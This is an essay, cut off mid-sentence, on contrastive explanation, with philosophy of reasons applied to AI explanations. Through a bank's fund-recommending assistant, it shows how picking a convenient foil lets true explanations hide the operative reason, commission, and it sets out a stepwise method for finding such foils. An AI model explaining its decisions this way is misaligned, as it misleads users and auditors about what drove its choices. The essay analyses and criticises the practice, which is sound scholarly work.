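# Cherry-picked contrast classes and the hiding of an AI system's operative reasons

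## What is a contrast class, and why does the reason given depend on it?

An explanation of a choice usually answers a comparative question. Someone who asks why a bank refused a loan may want to know why it refused rather than granted the loan, why it refused this applicant rather than her neighbour, or why it refused outright rather than offering a smaller sum. The applicant's debts might answer the first question but not the second, if her neighbour has the same debts. Philosophers call such explanations contrastive and have written about them at length since around 1980. Researchers later applied the idea to explaining the decisions of AI systems.

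The reason given for an AI system's decision depends on what the decision is compared with, so people who explain or criticise the system can often influence which reason is given by choosing the comparison. They may choose one that makes a consideration look decisive when another mattered more, and every sentence of the explanation may still be true. The vocabulary for describing this comes mostly from philosophy, and most of the examples don't involve computers.

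### Fact, foil and contrast class

The standard example, which Gijsbers (2011) takes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen in *Explanation and determination*, is the question of why Adam ate the apple. Van Fraassen noted that the question is ambiguous. It might mean why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away, why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why Adam, rather than Satan, ate it. "Because he was hungry" may answer the first question well, but it does not answer the second, since a pear would also have satisfied his hunger.

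In the question "why A rather than B?", A is the fact, which is what happened or what someone chose, and B is the foil, which did not happen. The contrast class is the set of alternatives against which one explains the choice. A question can have an unstated foil. Gijsbers reads a bare "why A?" as "why A rather than not A?", which gives every explanation the same form.

A contrast class can be much smaller than the menu, meaning all the options that were available. A host who could have cooked any of forty dishes may explain only why she chose lasagna over one of the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism* gives an example in which the guests are vegetarian. Their diet is a reason to make vegetable lasagna rather than roast duck, but not a reason to make it rather than mushroom risotto. Contrastivists about reasons hold that it is incomplete to ask whether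 the diet is simply a reason to make lasagna, because a consideration is a reason for an option only relative to a set of alternatives. This claim goes beyond the truism that what one should do depends on what one can do, because even if the menu stays the same, the guests' diet is a reason relative to one pair of dishes and not relative to another.

Opponents can reply that reasons have weights, and that "a reason for lasagna rather than duck" just means a stronger reason for lasagna than for duck. Snedegar, in *Reason Claims and Contrastivism about Reasons*, objects that "rather than" ordinarily means something closer to "and not", which creates a problem for opponents. For someone who lives twenty miles from campus and does not want to arrive exhausted, the distance is a reason to drive rather than cycle, and also a reason to cycle rather than run. If "a reason for A rather than B" means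 "a reason for A and not a reason for B", the distance both is and is not a reason to cycle. If it means "a reason for A and a reason against B", the distance counts both for and against cycling because of the same wish to avoid exhaustion, which Snedegar finds implausible.

The argument has not closed the question. Snedegar allows for a "shallow" contrastivism on which comparative talk about reasons still rests on non-comparative weights underneath. Both camps agree, however, that the guests' diet separates lasagna from duck and does not separate it from risotto, and an account of how explanations shift needs no more than that. (Whether some contrasts are more legitimate than others is a separate dispute.)

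### Justifying reasons and operative reasons

The guests' diet favours lasagna over duck even if the host forgot about it and passed over the duck because it was expensive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. These are also called justifying and operative reasons, respectively, and an older version of the entry gives "the agent's operative reason" as a variant.

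The reason that justifies an action can differ from the reason that motivates it, even when the action is a good one. A finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks that will reduce child obesity, which justifies the tax. If she is corrupt, she may be introducing it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The two reasons can differ even when the agent knows of the good one. Someone can see two reasons to hoover early in the morning, that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, and act on only one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this possibility is central to the philosopher Donald Davidson's 1963 argument that the reasons for which people act are causes of what they do.

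An AI system's operative reason is a consideration that actually led it to its choice, rather than one that would merely justify the choice. This definition is looser than the usual one in philosophy, which requires the agent to act in light of the consideration, and it leaves open whether the system deliberates at all. It also makes identifying an operative reason a question of cause and effect, which can't be settled by studying the merits of the choice, just as studying the merits of a sugar tax won't show whether the minister is corrupt.

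### Lipton's Difference Condition

Only some causes of an event will answer a given contrastive question. Lipton's *Making a Difference* retells an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University in Australia in 1979 rather than to Oxford. An invitation from Monash and a desire to go where he had good friends were both causes of the trip. The invitation explains why he went to Monash rather than Oxford, but the desire does not, because he had good friends at Oxford too. Lewis concluded that a contrastive explanation must cite a cause of the fact (going to Monash) that would not have been a cause of the foil (going to Oxford).

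Lipton showed that this rule accepts causes that don't explain the contrast. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis too. The Monash invitation would still satisfy the rule, because it would be a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, had he gone there. But it would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. In the original case, the invitation explained the contrast only because Oxford had not sent one. Lipton's Difference Condition therefore requires an answer to "why P rather than Q?" to cite a cause of P together with the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q, that is, in the course of events in which Q failed to happen.

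A cause can therefore explain a fact relative to one foil but not relative to another. A runner's steroids explain why she beat a rival who took none, but not why she beat a rival who also took them.

Lipton modelled the condition on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for causes by comparing two cases that differ in only one likely cause. The foil is therefore often another case rather than another option. A peasant may attribute a famine in India to drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for failing to stock enough food. Lipton suggests that they are answering different questions. The drought explains why there is famine in India this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves may explain why there is famine in India rather than in other countries.

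Gijsbers thinks it is a mistake to treat comparisons with other options like comparisons with other cases. Options within one case exclude each other, as eating an apple excludes throwing it away, but a famine in India does not rule out a famine in another country. On this view, a comparison between cases is a pair of explanations, one for each case, that rest on the same generalisation. For Lipton, the second case typically stands in for how the first would have differed had it turned out otherwise, which nobody can observe. Some explanations of AI decisions compare a system's output with another it could have given, and others compare one applicant's refusal with another's acceptance. It helps to know which kind of comparison is being made, because the second requires someone to select a further set of circumstances.

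Lipton acknowledged that the condition leaves some questions open. It does not define "corresponding," although some absences plainly don't correspond. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that has nothing to do with Oxford. Real histories also usually differ in more than one cause, and the condition does not determine which difference an explanation should cite. So an explainer still has some choice about what to cite, even after everyone has agreed on the foil.

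### The counterfactual dependence test and its two slots

To check whether a consideration made a difference, one can ask what would have happened if it had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) states this test for a model of variables and equations. Suppose the consideration X has actual value x, and the outcome Y has actual value y. Then Y counterfactually depends on X if there are other values x′ and y′ such that setting X to x′ yields Y = y′. Setting X means overriding whatever normally determines it while leaving the other equations unchanged.

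The definition requires only that *some* x′ and *some* y′ exist. Anyone applying the test to a particular choice must specify both x′, the value that replaces the consideration, and y′, the option to compare with the actual choice. For example, suppose a host gives lasagna 7 points for taste, risotto 6 and duck 9, subtracts 10 points from any dish the guests will not eat, and cooks the dish with the highest score.

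| Guests | Lasagna | Risotto | Duck | Host cooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarians (the actual guests) | 7 | 6 | −1 | lasagna |
| Meat-eaters | 7 | 6 | 9 | duck |
| People who eat fish but no meat | 7 | 6 | −1 | lasagna |

If meat-eaters replaced the vegetarians, duck would overtake lasagna, so the choice of lasagna over duck depended on the guests' diet. Their diet made no difference to the choice of lasagna over risotto, because lasagna leads risotto by a point in every row, entirely because of the host's own taste. If people who eat fish but no meat replaced the vegetarians instead, duck would stay at −1, and the comparison with duck would no longer show any dependence on diet, although the host would be following the same rule as before.

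In a philosophers' example of the replacement slot, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. The theft made her ill if the alternative was to leave the shop empty-handed or steal a Bath bun, but not if the alternative was to pay for the same cake. The outcome and its foil are the same in both comparisons (ill rather than well), so specifying the foil more carefully won't remove the ambiguity. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer therefore treats causation as a relation with four places: *c* rather than *c\** caused *e* rather than *e\**. A claim with all four places filled is true or false whoever makes it, but if one is left blank, "the theft made her ill" and "the theft did not make her ill" can both seem true.

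The test can also miss a cause. Two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing this, doesn't fire. Had the first not fired, the second would have, so the death does not depend on the first assassin's shot. Philosophers call this pre-emption. One repair is to remove the first shot while holding fixed the fact that the second assassin didn't fire. The dictator then survives, so the shot counts as a cause. Reasons can back each other up in the same way. The person who hoovers early to annoy a neighbour might have hoovered early anyway because they had no time later. A consideration that passes the test for a given pair of values made a difference between those values, but one that fails may still have been operative.

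### Why people explain by contrast

Without a contrast, an explanation would have to give an event's full causal history, which nobody could use. The full history of a fire includes the oxygen, the spark, the fuel and everything that brought them together. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveyed over 250 social science publications on explanation to draw lessons for AI research. Two of its main findings are that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, and that they rarely if ever expect the complete cause. They pick one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number, and Miller adds that cognitive biases influence the selection.

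The explainer can use the foil to make that selection. People often ask for an explanation when something has surprised them, and the foil is what they had expected, so it indicates which part of the story they are missing. Suzy's doctor wants to know why she is ill rather than well, and doesn't need to know how she got the cake. A friend who is worried about her shoplifting might care mostly about how she got it. Lipton points out that the fully general question, "why did this happen rather than not happen?", is also awkward to answer, because it requires a view on what would have been different earlier if the event had not occurred. For most events that is very unclear. If a match had failed to light, for example, someone might or might not still have struck it.

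A more specific foil makes a question easier to answer because the explainer can take more for granted. In an example that Gijsbers discusses, Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers*. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out at all, because the question about *Candide* treats it as given that he would see one of the two. Gijsbers derives from this the general rule that a question never becomes harder to answer when its foil becomes more specific. Any explanation of why Lipton saw *Jumpers* rather than reading a book also explains why he saw it rather than rereading *Gravity's Rainbow* for the twenty-second time. But if the answer to the second question is that he was sick of that novel, it may not explain why he didn't read some other book. Narrowing the foil reduces what the answer has to account for, which is convenient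 in ordinary conversation but can also help someone hide a reason.

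## How can a true explanation hide what decided the matter?

In a well-known story, a priest asks the American bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed instead of earning an honest living, but Sutton told him why he robbed banks instead of, for example, corner shops. Evolving Thoughts' *50 words for snow 7* (2017), a blog post on the philosophy of science, points out this mismatch. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel used the story in 1981 to argue that explanations depend on contrasts.

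The story is apocryphal. O'Toole (2013), in *I rob banks because that's where the money is*, traced the line to a magazine article of January 1951. The earliest interview he found in which Sutton uses it dates from March 1952. Sutton had been stealing jewels from society women, but jewels were getting hard to sell, so he went back to banks because "that's where the money is". The foil there really was another kind of loot, and the answer fitted. In his 1976 memoir Sutton denied ever saying the line, but added that he probably would have if anybody had asked. He then said he robbed banks because he loved doing it, an answer that would have satisfied the priest. If the memoir is right, the famous reply is true but omits his operative reason for being a robber at all.

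Sutton's reply is funny because most people notice the mismatch at once. A mismatch is much harder to notice when the explainer stays on the subject and changes only the alternative.

### A recommendation with two reasons

Suppose a bank uses an AI assistant to recommend investment funds. The assistant gives each fund points for how well it fits the client and points for the commission it pays the bank, adds the two, and recommends the fund with the highest total. For one client, the menu looks like this:

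| Fund | Fit | Commission | Total | Total without commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 |

The assistant recommends A, and the client asks why. The bank can truthfully tell her that the assistant chose A rather than B because A suits her better. A and B pay the same commission, so the choice between them depended only on fit. But C suits her better than A does, and the assistant rejected it because it pays the bank much less. If the bank removed commission from the scores of all four funds, the assistant would recommend C.

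To see how much each consideration did in a given comparison, one can subtract. Let *w* be the weight the assistant gives to a consideration, and let *a* and *b* be the scores of funds A and B on it. Then:

contribution to "A rather than B" = *w* × (*a* − *b*)

A positive contribution favours the fact and a negative one favours the foil. The contributions of all the considerations add up to A's lead over B. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, used the same calculation to generate explanations of exercise recommendations. In the fund example both weights are 1, which gives:

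| Comparison | Contribution of fit | Contribution of commission | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rather than B | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| A rather than C | −2 | +4 | +2 |
| A rather than D | +1 | +2 | +3 |

A leads B entirely because of fit. C fits better than A, so A can beat C only if commission makes up the difference.

Fit, the reason the bank cited, was an operative reason too, because A and B would tie at 5 points each if the assistant ignored it. But fit can't explain why the client received a 6-point fund when the menu contained an 8-point one. She would presumably want to know that, and only the commission explains it.

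We can divide a fund's lead neatly between fit and commission because the assistant's score is a simple sum. If the bank counted commission only for funds above some minimum fit, the two would interact, and nobody could divide the lead this way. The bank could still choose its comparison, and the client would find it harder to check.

### How a provider finds a convenient foil

A provider that wants to keep commission out of its explanation can proceed as follows:

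1. List the alternatives to A and work out what each consideration contributes to A's lead over each of them.
2. Find an alternative that ties with A on commission. In this menu, that is B.
3. Report only that comparison: "We recommended A rather than B because it suits you better."

This works whenever some alternative pays at least as much commission as A. Because A has the highest total, it must beat any such fund on fit. A fund that pays more than A would serve the bank even better than one that pays the same. If the menu included a fund E, with 2 points for fit and 7 for commission, the bank could truthfully say that it recommended A even though E would have earned it more. The client might take this as a sign of restraint. The method fails only if A pays more than every other fund, and then the bank would have to compare A with the fund whose commission came closest.

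A longer menu makes a tie more likely. A tie also becomes more likely if the bank is willing to compare clients as well as funds. It could then explain why this client was offered A when another was offered something else, and it may have thousands of other clients to choose from.

In his review of Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation*, Stephen Turner raised this worry more generally, asking whether any explanation, "no matter how daft", could find a contrast against which it has some power. The answer is no for the bank's assistant, because it gives no points for the length of a fund's name, so no choice of foil can make it true that the name decided anything. The provider can only promote a consideration that contributed to the score. This limits how it can mislead people, but it also makes the explanation hard to challenge, because an auditor who checks the claim about fit will find that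 it is true.

The provider can also leave the foil out and say only, "We recommended A because it suits you." Like Adam's hunger in the apple example, this reason explains the choice over some alternatives but not others, and the client has to supply the alternative herself. If she assumes A was compared with every fund on offer, she will wrongly conclude that no other fund would have suited her better. If she complains later, the bank can reply that it was comparing A with B.

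### What counts as laundering

Laundering a reason means choosing a contrast because it makes an acceptable consideration look decisive while another consideration decided the matter. As a working definition, someone launders a reason when all of the following hold:

- The explanation is true of the foil it uses.
- The explainer picked that foil because of the reason it would produce.
- The audience's question was about other alternatives, or about more alternatives than that one.
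- The explainer withheld a contrast that fell within the question and would have pointed to the other consideration.

The bank meets all four if it searched for B in the way described above. Its client asked why she should buy A, a question that covers every fund she could have bought instead, and the bank did not disclose the comparison with C.

Laundering is a form of paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. The paper distinguishes paltering from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, which passively leaves out relevant information. If the bank claimed that A suits the client better than C, it would be lying outright. If it gave no reason and never mentioned commission, it would only be omitting information. When it launders, it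 also omits information, but it gives the client a true statement that discourages her from looking for what is missing.

Honest explainers leave out most contrasts too. If the client had said she was torn between A and B, "A suits you better" would answer her question. The bank would not be laundering anything, even if it was relieved that commission had not come up. (Financial rules might still require it to disclose the commission, whichever funds she asked about.) So whether the sentence is a fair answer or a laundered one depends on what the client asked, and a transcript of the sentence alone won't show that.

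An explainer can also use the wrong foil by mistake. An adviser might assume that the client is asking about B because most clients ask about that fund. Turner's review describes a grimmer case, which Garfinkel took from an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. The article recommended lobotomies for rioters, arguing that because some people riot and others don't, some difference between individuals must be responsible. But comparing rioters with people who live in the same conditions and don't riot leaves those conditions out of the explanation, even if they caused the riot, just as comparing A with B leaves out commission. Garfinkel attributed this to the writers' commitment to explaining things through individuals. On that reading, they misled themselves as well as their readers and weren't deliberately hiding anything.

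Picking a foil for its result can be hard to distinguish from drifting towards it. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, suggest that explainers may prefer foils for which they can give a coherent explanation, but leave this to later experiments. If they are right, a sincere adviser who finds the comparison with B easy to talk about and the comparison with C awkward may come to think that clients are asking about B. Software could also come to favour certain foils without anyone intending it. If a bank adjusted its explanation program until clients complained less, the program might favour foils that tie on commission, because those explanations attract few complaints. The choice of foil would then depend on the result it gives, which is what the definition concerns, although responsibility would be harder to assign.

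### The same method in a critic's hands

A critic who wants to make the assistant look corrupt can use the same freedom. Suppose a second client comes to the bank. The commissions are unchanged, but the funds fit this client differently:

| Fund | Fit | Commission | Total | Contribution of fit to A's lead | Contribution of commission to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 14 | – | – |
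| B | 4 | 5 | 9 | +5 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 | +6 | +4 |
| D | 8 | 3 | 11 | +1 | +2 |

The assistant again recommends A, but this time A is the fund that suits the client best, so removing commission from the scores would not change the recommendation. The critic can still pick D, the alternative closest to A on fit, and report that the assistant preferred A to D mainly because A pays the bank more. That is true, since commission accounts for two of the three points by which A leads D. If D had suited the client as well as A does, the critic could have dropped "mainly", even though choosing A would not have left the client worse off.

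The critic's statement meets the same four conditions as the bank's. It is true, and the critic chose the comparison with D because of the result it gave. The public presumably wants to know whether commissions steer clients towards worse funds, which is a question about the whole menu. The critic also withheld the comparisons with B and C, in which fit contributed more than commission did.

The critic could fairly have made a nearly identical accusation about the first client, that the assistant preferred A to C because A pays the bank more. If fit and commission are the only considerations, and a fund fits better than the recommended one but still loses, then commission changed the recommendation. C was such a fund for the first client, but the second client's menu has none. A comparison in which the recommended fund leads entirely on fit doesn't clear the bank, because another fund may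 still have lost on commission. Each side can therefore find a comparison that helps its case, but how much a consideration contributes to one comparison doesn't settle whether it changed the outcome.

### How people work out the missing foil

Whether this deceives people depends partly on what comparison they read into an explanation. Miller's survey of the social sciences reports the common view that people are good at inferring an unstated foil. Besch and Gerstenberg tested how people do this. They divided 200 American adults into four groups and gave them all the same 15 short vignettes. In one vignette, Sally opens a window. One group then read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three more specific questions the speaker had meant. The other three groups never saw the question. One judged what could happen next, another judged which alternative was closest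 to what had happened, and the third judged what could have happened instead.

Judgments of what could have happened instead best predicted which foils people chose. Across the 45 answer options, these judgments correlated with the foil choices at 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for expectations formed before the event. In one version of the story, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before anything happens, a reader might expect Frank to act. Learning that Sally opened the window changed which alternatives seemed relevant, and people mostly took the question to be why she hadn't turned on the air conditioning.

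This suggests that a client who asks "why A?" is thinking of funds the bank might plausibly have recommended instead. By the bank's scores, C is the runner-up and B is a poor fit that few advisers would suggest, so she probably doesn't have B, the convenient foil, in mind. But Besch and Gerstenberg told participants to assume that the questioner knew as much about the scene as they did. The bank knows its commissions and all the funds it offers, whereas the client may never have heard of C. If she hasn't, she can't object that the bank ignored it.

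Even with the same information, people agreed only partly about what a questioner meant. Besch and Gerstenberg measured how well one half of the participants' choices predicted the other half's, using cross-entropy, where lower is better. The score was 0.86, compared with about 1.10 for guessing evenly among three options. People do infer foils systematically, but in many ordinary cases they can honestly disagree about which foil a bare "why?" implies. An explainer can exploit that ambiguity and later claim to have misunderstood.

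In the same paper, four language models did the task. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice matched the participants' most frequent choice in 12 of the 15 vignettes, GPT-5.2's in 10, Mistral-7B's in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B's in 5. Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident wrong answers, and all four models scored worse on it than uniform guessing would have. Newer models may do better. But a chatbot asked only "why?" can pick the wrong foil without any strategy, and Besch and Gerstenberg advise that people who question chatbots may need to state the foil they mean.

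### Whether people notice a substituted question

Sutton answered a question that the priest hadn't asked, and psychologists have studied how often listeners catch politicians doing this. In the first experiment in *The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011), 333 people watched a four-minute mock debate. A moderator asked one of the speakers about either health care or illegal drug use, and he gave the same answer about health care in both versions. Afterwards, the viewers tried to identify which of four questions he had been asked.

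Among viewers who saw him answer the question he was asked, 85% remembered it. Among those who saw him dodge, only 45% did, and 40% believed he had been asked about health care. Recall after a dodge depended heavily on what viewers were told to pay attention to. The real question was recalled by 39% of those given no particular instructions, 25% of those told to think about whether they liked the speakers, which is no better than chance, and 69% of those told to check whether the speakers answered. The dodging answer wasn't hard to classify, since 94% of the 48 other people who read it on its own matched it to the health care question.

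Two of the later experiments are relevant to written explanations. In one, listeners rated a speaker who fluently answered a similar question more highly than one who haltingly answered the actual question. Medical Xpress' *Artful dodgers* (2011) reports that in the other, detection of the dodge rose from 39% to 88% when the text of the question stayed visible during the answer.

A change of foil is probably harder to catch than these dodges. The speaker in the debate moved from drugs to health care, so anyone who remembered the question could see that the answer didn't address it. But a bank that switches from C to B is still talking about why it recommended A. Keeping the client's question on the screen might not help her much either, because "Why did you recommend A?" fits both foils. The experiments didn't test this, but they show that people often miss a bigger substitution when nobody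 has told them to look for one.

Thinking in terms of one contrast may also make people worse at finding other causes. In Vasilyeva and Lombrozo's *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation* (2020), 340 adults tried to discover noisy patterns that predicted an outcome, and they needed patterns along more than one dimension to predict it as accurately as possible. Some committed to one contrast, comparing either the agent with other agents (as in Adam rather than Satan) or the thing acted on with other things (as in the apple rather than another fruit). Committing to a contrast made it harder to discover other patterns that predicted the outcome.

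The participants in that study produced explanations, while a bank's client only receives one. If the effect carries over, a laundered explanation would omit the commission and also make the client less likely to discover it herself. She would be thinking about how A and B differ, and their commission is the same.

### When the AI system chooses the foil

The study by Buçinca and colleagues is closest to the bank's situation, because its AI system chose the foil for the user. Participants picked the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The system recommended pilates and added that many people would choose resistance training. Its explanation was that resistance training might build more muscle, but pilates would do more for her flexibility.

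The analysis covered 628 participants in five groups. One group had no AI help, and another saw recommendations with ordinary explanations that mentioned no foil. A third saw explanations like Natalie's, in which the foil was the choice predicted by a model of lay people's decisions. A fourth saw explanations in which the foil was a randomly selected exercise, still presented as many people's choice. The last group chose first, and the system then used each person's choice as the foil.

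Participants who saw a random foil felt about as competent, as free in their choices and as connected to the AI system (a measure that included trust) as those who saw a predicted one. But they may have learned less. On a later test without AI help, the group with random foils answered 41% of questions correctly and the group with predicted foils 47%, a difference that was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.09). The group whose explanations mentioned no foil scored 39%, and the group that never had AI help scored 32%. The researchers caution that the difference between a good and a bad foil was small in this task, because even a randomly chosen exercise was usually a fairly reasonable option.

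The results are more worrying for questions on which the system was wrong. The researchers had it give a suboptimal recommendation in about 29% of cases, each paired with an even worse foil. Participants followed the bad recommendation 58% of the time with a predicted foil, 54% with a random foil, 59% when the foil was their own earlier choice, and 58% when the explanation had no foil. On these questions, people with AI help chose correctly only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. Buçinca and colleagues think that participants compared two poor options and settled for the better one, and they suggest testing foils that are better than the recommendation. In the fund example, that would mean showing the client fund C.

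In those cases, the wrong recommendations came from the model of lay people's choices, but the program computed its explanations with weights learned from an exercise expert. Participants therefore read considerations that favoured the recommendation over the foil but had not produced it. The researchers did this to control the system's errors and were not hiding a reason, so it wasn't laundering. Still, more than half of the answers went along with the recommendation.

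None of these experiments tests a deliberately swapped foil, and no published study seems to. The random foils in the exercise study concealed nothing, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether the comparison was the one they cared about. A direct test would take a decision like the bank's, compare it with B for some people and with C for others, and ask both groups how much the commission had mattered. It could also show only some participants the full menu beforehand, since a client who knows about C might ask why the bank left it out.

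## Is any comparison as good as another?

If all comparisons were equally legitimate, nobody could object when the bank explained its recommendation by comparing fund A with fund B, because the bank would have chosen one of several questions and answered it truthfully. Philosophers of science had much the same dispute in the 1980s, about a theory in which the context of a conversation determines both what a "why?" question is about and what can count as an answer.

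### Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and builds a why-question from three parts. The topic is the statement that someone wants explained. The contrast class, in his version, includes the topic as well as its alternatives. The relevance relation determines what sort of thing may count as a reason. With topic P, contrast class X and relevance relation R, the question is:

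Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

The same words can be used with different contrast classes, as with Adam's apple, and with different relevance relations. Suppose a conductor in a power station has warped, and someone asks why. An engineer may want the events that led up to the warping, such as human error or moisture in a switch. If she already knows those, she may want the standing conditions that let those events warp the conductor, such as a magnetic field of a certain strength. Someone who wrongly thinks the warping is useful may want to know its function. Only the context shows which of these the speaker is asking for.

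A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It asserts that P and A are true and that the other members of the contrast class X are false. For van Fraassen, the word "because" adds only that A bears the relation R to the topic and its contrast class. If someone asks him why he got up at seven and wants to know what led to it, he can reply that the milkman's clatter woke him. But if they want a motive, the clatter doesn't answer the question, and he would say that he had no real reason and got up from habit.

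Some why-questions should be rejected rather than answered. For van Fraassen, a why-question arises only if accepted background knowledge implies that its topic is true and the alternatives are false, and doesn't rule out every possible answer. The standard example is paresis, a disease that affects a small share of people with untreated syphilis. A doctor asked why John developed paresis and his brothers did not can answer that John had syphilis. But she should reject the question of why John developed it and other people with untreated syphilis did not, because medical knowledge implies that it has no answer.

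So even this permissive theory rules out some foils. It allows the bank's, because the assistant did recommend A and not B, and there is a true answer as to why.

Van Fraassen's criteria for judging answers include how probable the stated reason is, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether a better answer makes it irrelevant. Suppose a university admits a smaller share of women than of men, but only because women tend to apply to departments that reject more people. "Janet is a woman" then seems to explain why the university turned her down, until we learn that she applied to the history department. Given her department, her sex makes no difference to her chances. But these criteria only rank answers to the same question, and changing the comparison changes the question, so they give no grounds for preferring the comparison with C to the comparison with B.

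### Can anything explain anything?

The best-known objection concerns the relevance relation. Kitcher and Salmon (1997), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, a paper they first published in 1987, argued that the theory puts no limits on this relation, and that without limits almost anything can explain almost anything. Kitcher later gave a formal version, which Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, quotes. Applied to the bank's assistant, it runs as follows:

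1. Take any two true statements. Let T be "the assistant recommended this fund" and let N be "the fund's name has nine letters".
2. Make T the topic, and let the contrast class contain only T and its denial.
3. Define a relevance relation that holds between N and this topic and contrast class, and between nothing else.
4. Suppose that the background knowledge implies T and doesn't rule out N. The question then arises.
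5. Its only direct answer is "T, because N". The assistant recommended the fund because its name has nine letters.

The absurdity here comes from step 3, not from the contrast class, since everyone would accept "recommended rather than not recommended" as a fair comparison. Kitcher and Salmon also imagined someone asking why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another date that year, and wanting an answer in terms of astral influence. A true description of the stars and planets would then seem to qualify. Kitcher and Salmon held that the question should be rejected, and that van Fraassen had no way to reject it. If he added a restriction to exclude astrology, he would have to admit that explanatory power is an objective virtue of a theory, beyond its fit with what people observe, which he denied as an empiricist.

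Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen had stated a restriction in words: "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant." Accepted scientific theories first determine which factors are candidates, and the questioner's interests then select among them. Kitcher and Salmon quote the passage but, according to Lloyd and Anderson, treat it as a rule for grading answers rather than a reason to reject the question. Cani replies similarly and adds that an astrological answer would be unobjectionable in a community that accepted astrology.

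The reply works against the Kennedy case, but it depends on a restriction that appears nowhere in the formal definition of a question, so Kitcher and Salmon were right that topic, contrast class and relevance relation don't exclude silly answers on their own. Cani also goes too far in claiming that the astrological question cannot arise because present-day background knowledge contains no astrological theory. By van Fraassen's definition, a question fails to arise if the background rules out every answer, and leaving astrology out isn't the same as ruling it out. Lloyd and Anderson more carefully allow that a question can arise even though science offers no answer to it. In their example, Dick is asked to explain a case of lung cancer in terms of the patient's smoking history. If he has no scientific view about smoking, he can't reject the request on the word of his tarot reader and has to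 say that he doesn't know.

Lloyd and Anderson argue that the dispute over whether relevance is really objective makes no difference to how people give or assess explanations, since everyone has to consult current science either way. The dispute is even easier to set aside for an AI system, because an empiricist about electrons can still accept that a scoring program responds to some considerations and not to others.

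The restriction rules out silly answers, then, but it doesn't help the bank's client, because fit and commission both pass it.

### Choosing the question and choosing the answer

Someone's interests can determine which question they ask without determining which answer is correct. Cani repeats an example in which a driver dies in a crash. A doctor attributes the death to haemorrhage, a patrolman to negligence and a mechanic to a mechanical failure. Their professions explain why they look for different things, but if the car was in perfect order, the mechanic is wrong.

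Van Fraassen's own illustration supports the same point, perhaps unintentionally. A visitor complains that a tower's long shadow spoils his host's terrace. The host, an old Chevalier, says he built the tower in 1930 and made it 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 that year. A maid later tells the visitor that this is false. She says the Chevalier killed a woman he loved where the tower now stands, and vowed that its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love. Van Fraassen wanted to show that in some contexts a shadow's length can explain a tower's height, though the explanation normally runs the other way. Kitcher objected that the Chevalier's intention, not the shadow, explains the height. Either way, the host and the maid give rival accounts of why he chose that height. The visitor's curiosity leads him to ask about motives instead of optics,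 but it can't make either account true.

Reasons would be arbitrary if two people could agree on the topic, the contrast class and the relevance relation, give incompatible answers, and both be right. Nothing in van Fraassen's theory allows that. When the client asks what moved the assistant to choose A rather than C, the answer is commission, and both the bank and its critics would have to accept that answer. They disagree in public because they are answering different questions.

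Interests still matter when we judge how strongly a reason favours the topic. To judge this, we have to set aside some of what we know, since anyone who knows that the assistant chose A already gives that choice a probability of 1. Van Fraassen concedes that context determines which knowledge to keep, and that neither he nor his rivals can say much about how. So people with different interests may disagree about how good an answer is even when they agree that it is true.

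A provider can also exploit the relevance relation without changing the foil. If the client asks what led the assistant to prefer A to C, the bank might reply that A has been less volatile. That may be true, and it may be a good reason to hold A, but the assistant gives no points for low volatility, so the bank would be giving a justifying reason when the client had asked for an operative one.

### How freely may reasons vary?

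A related difficulty arises in ethics for contrastivism, the view that reasons are relative to sets of alternatives. If a consideration can be a reason relative to one set of options but not another, it might vary between sets without any pattern. Snedegar (2013) raises this problem for his own contrastivist view in *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion*. Suppose that wanting to get fit gives someone a reason to jog rather than walk, and to walk rather than drive. It should then also give them a reason to jog rather than drive. Similarly, if Bill's high blood pressure is a reason to order fish when the choices are fish, pork and beef, it should still be a reason to order fish rather than beef if the restaurant runs out of pork. Without such links between sets of options, Bill would have to start deliberating again whenever an option appeared or dropped out.

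Snedegar secures the links by tying reasons to objectives, which may be desires, goals or values:

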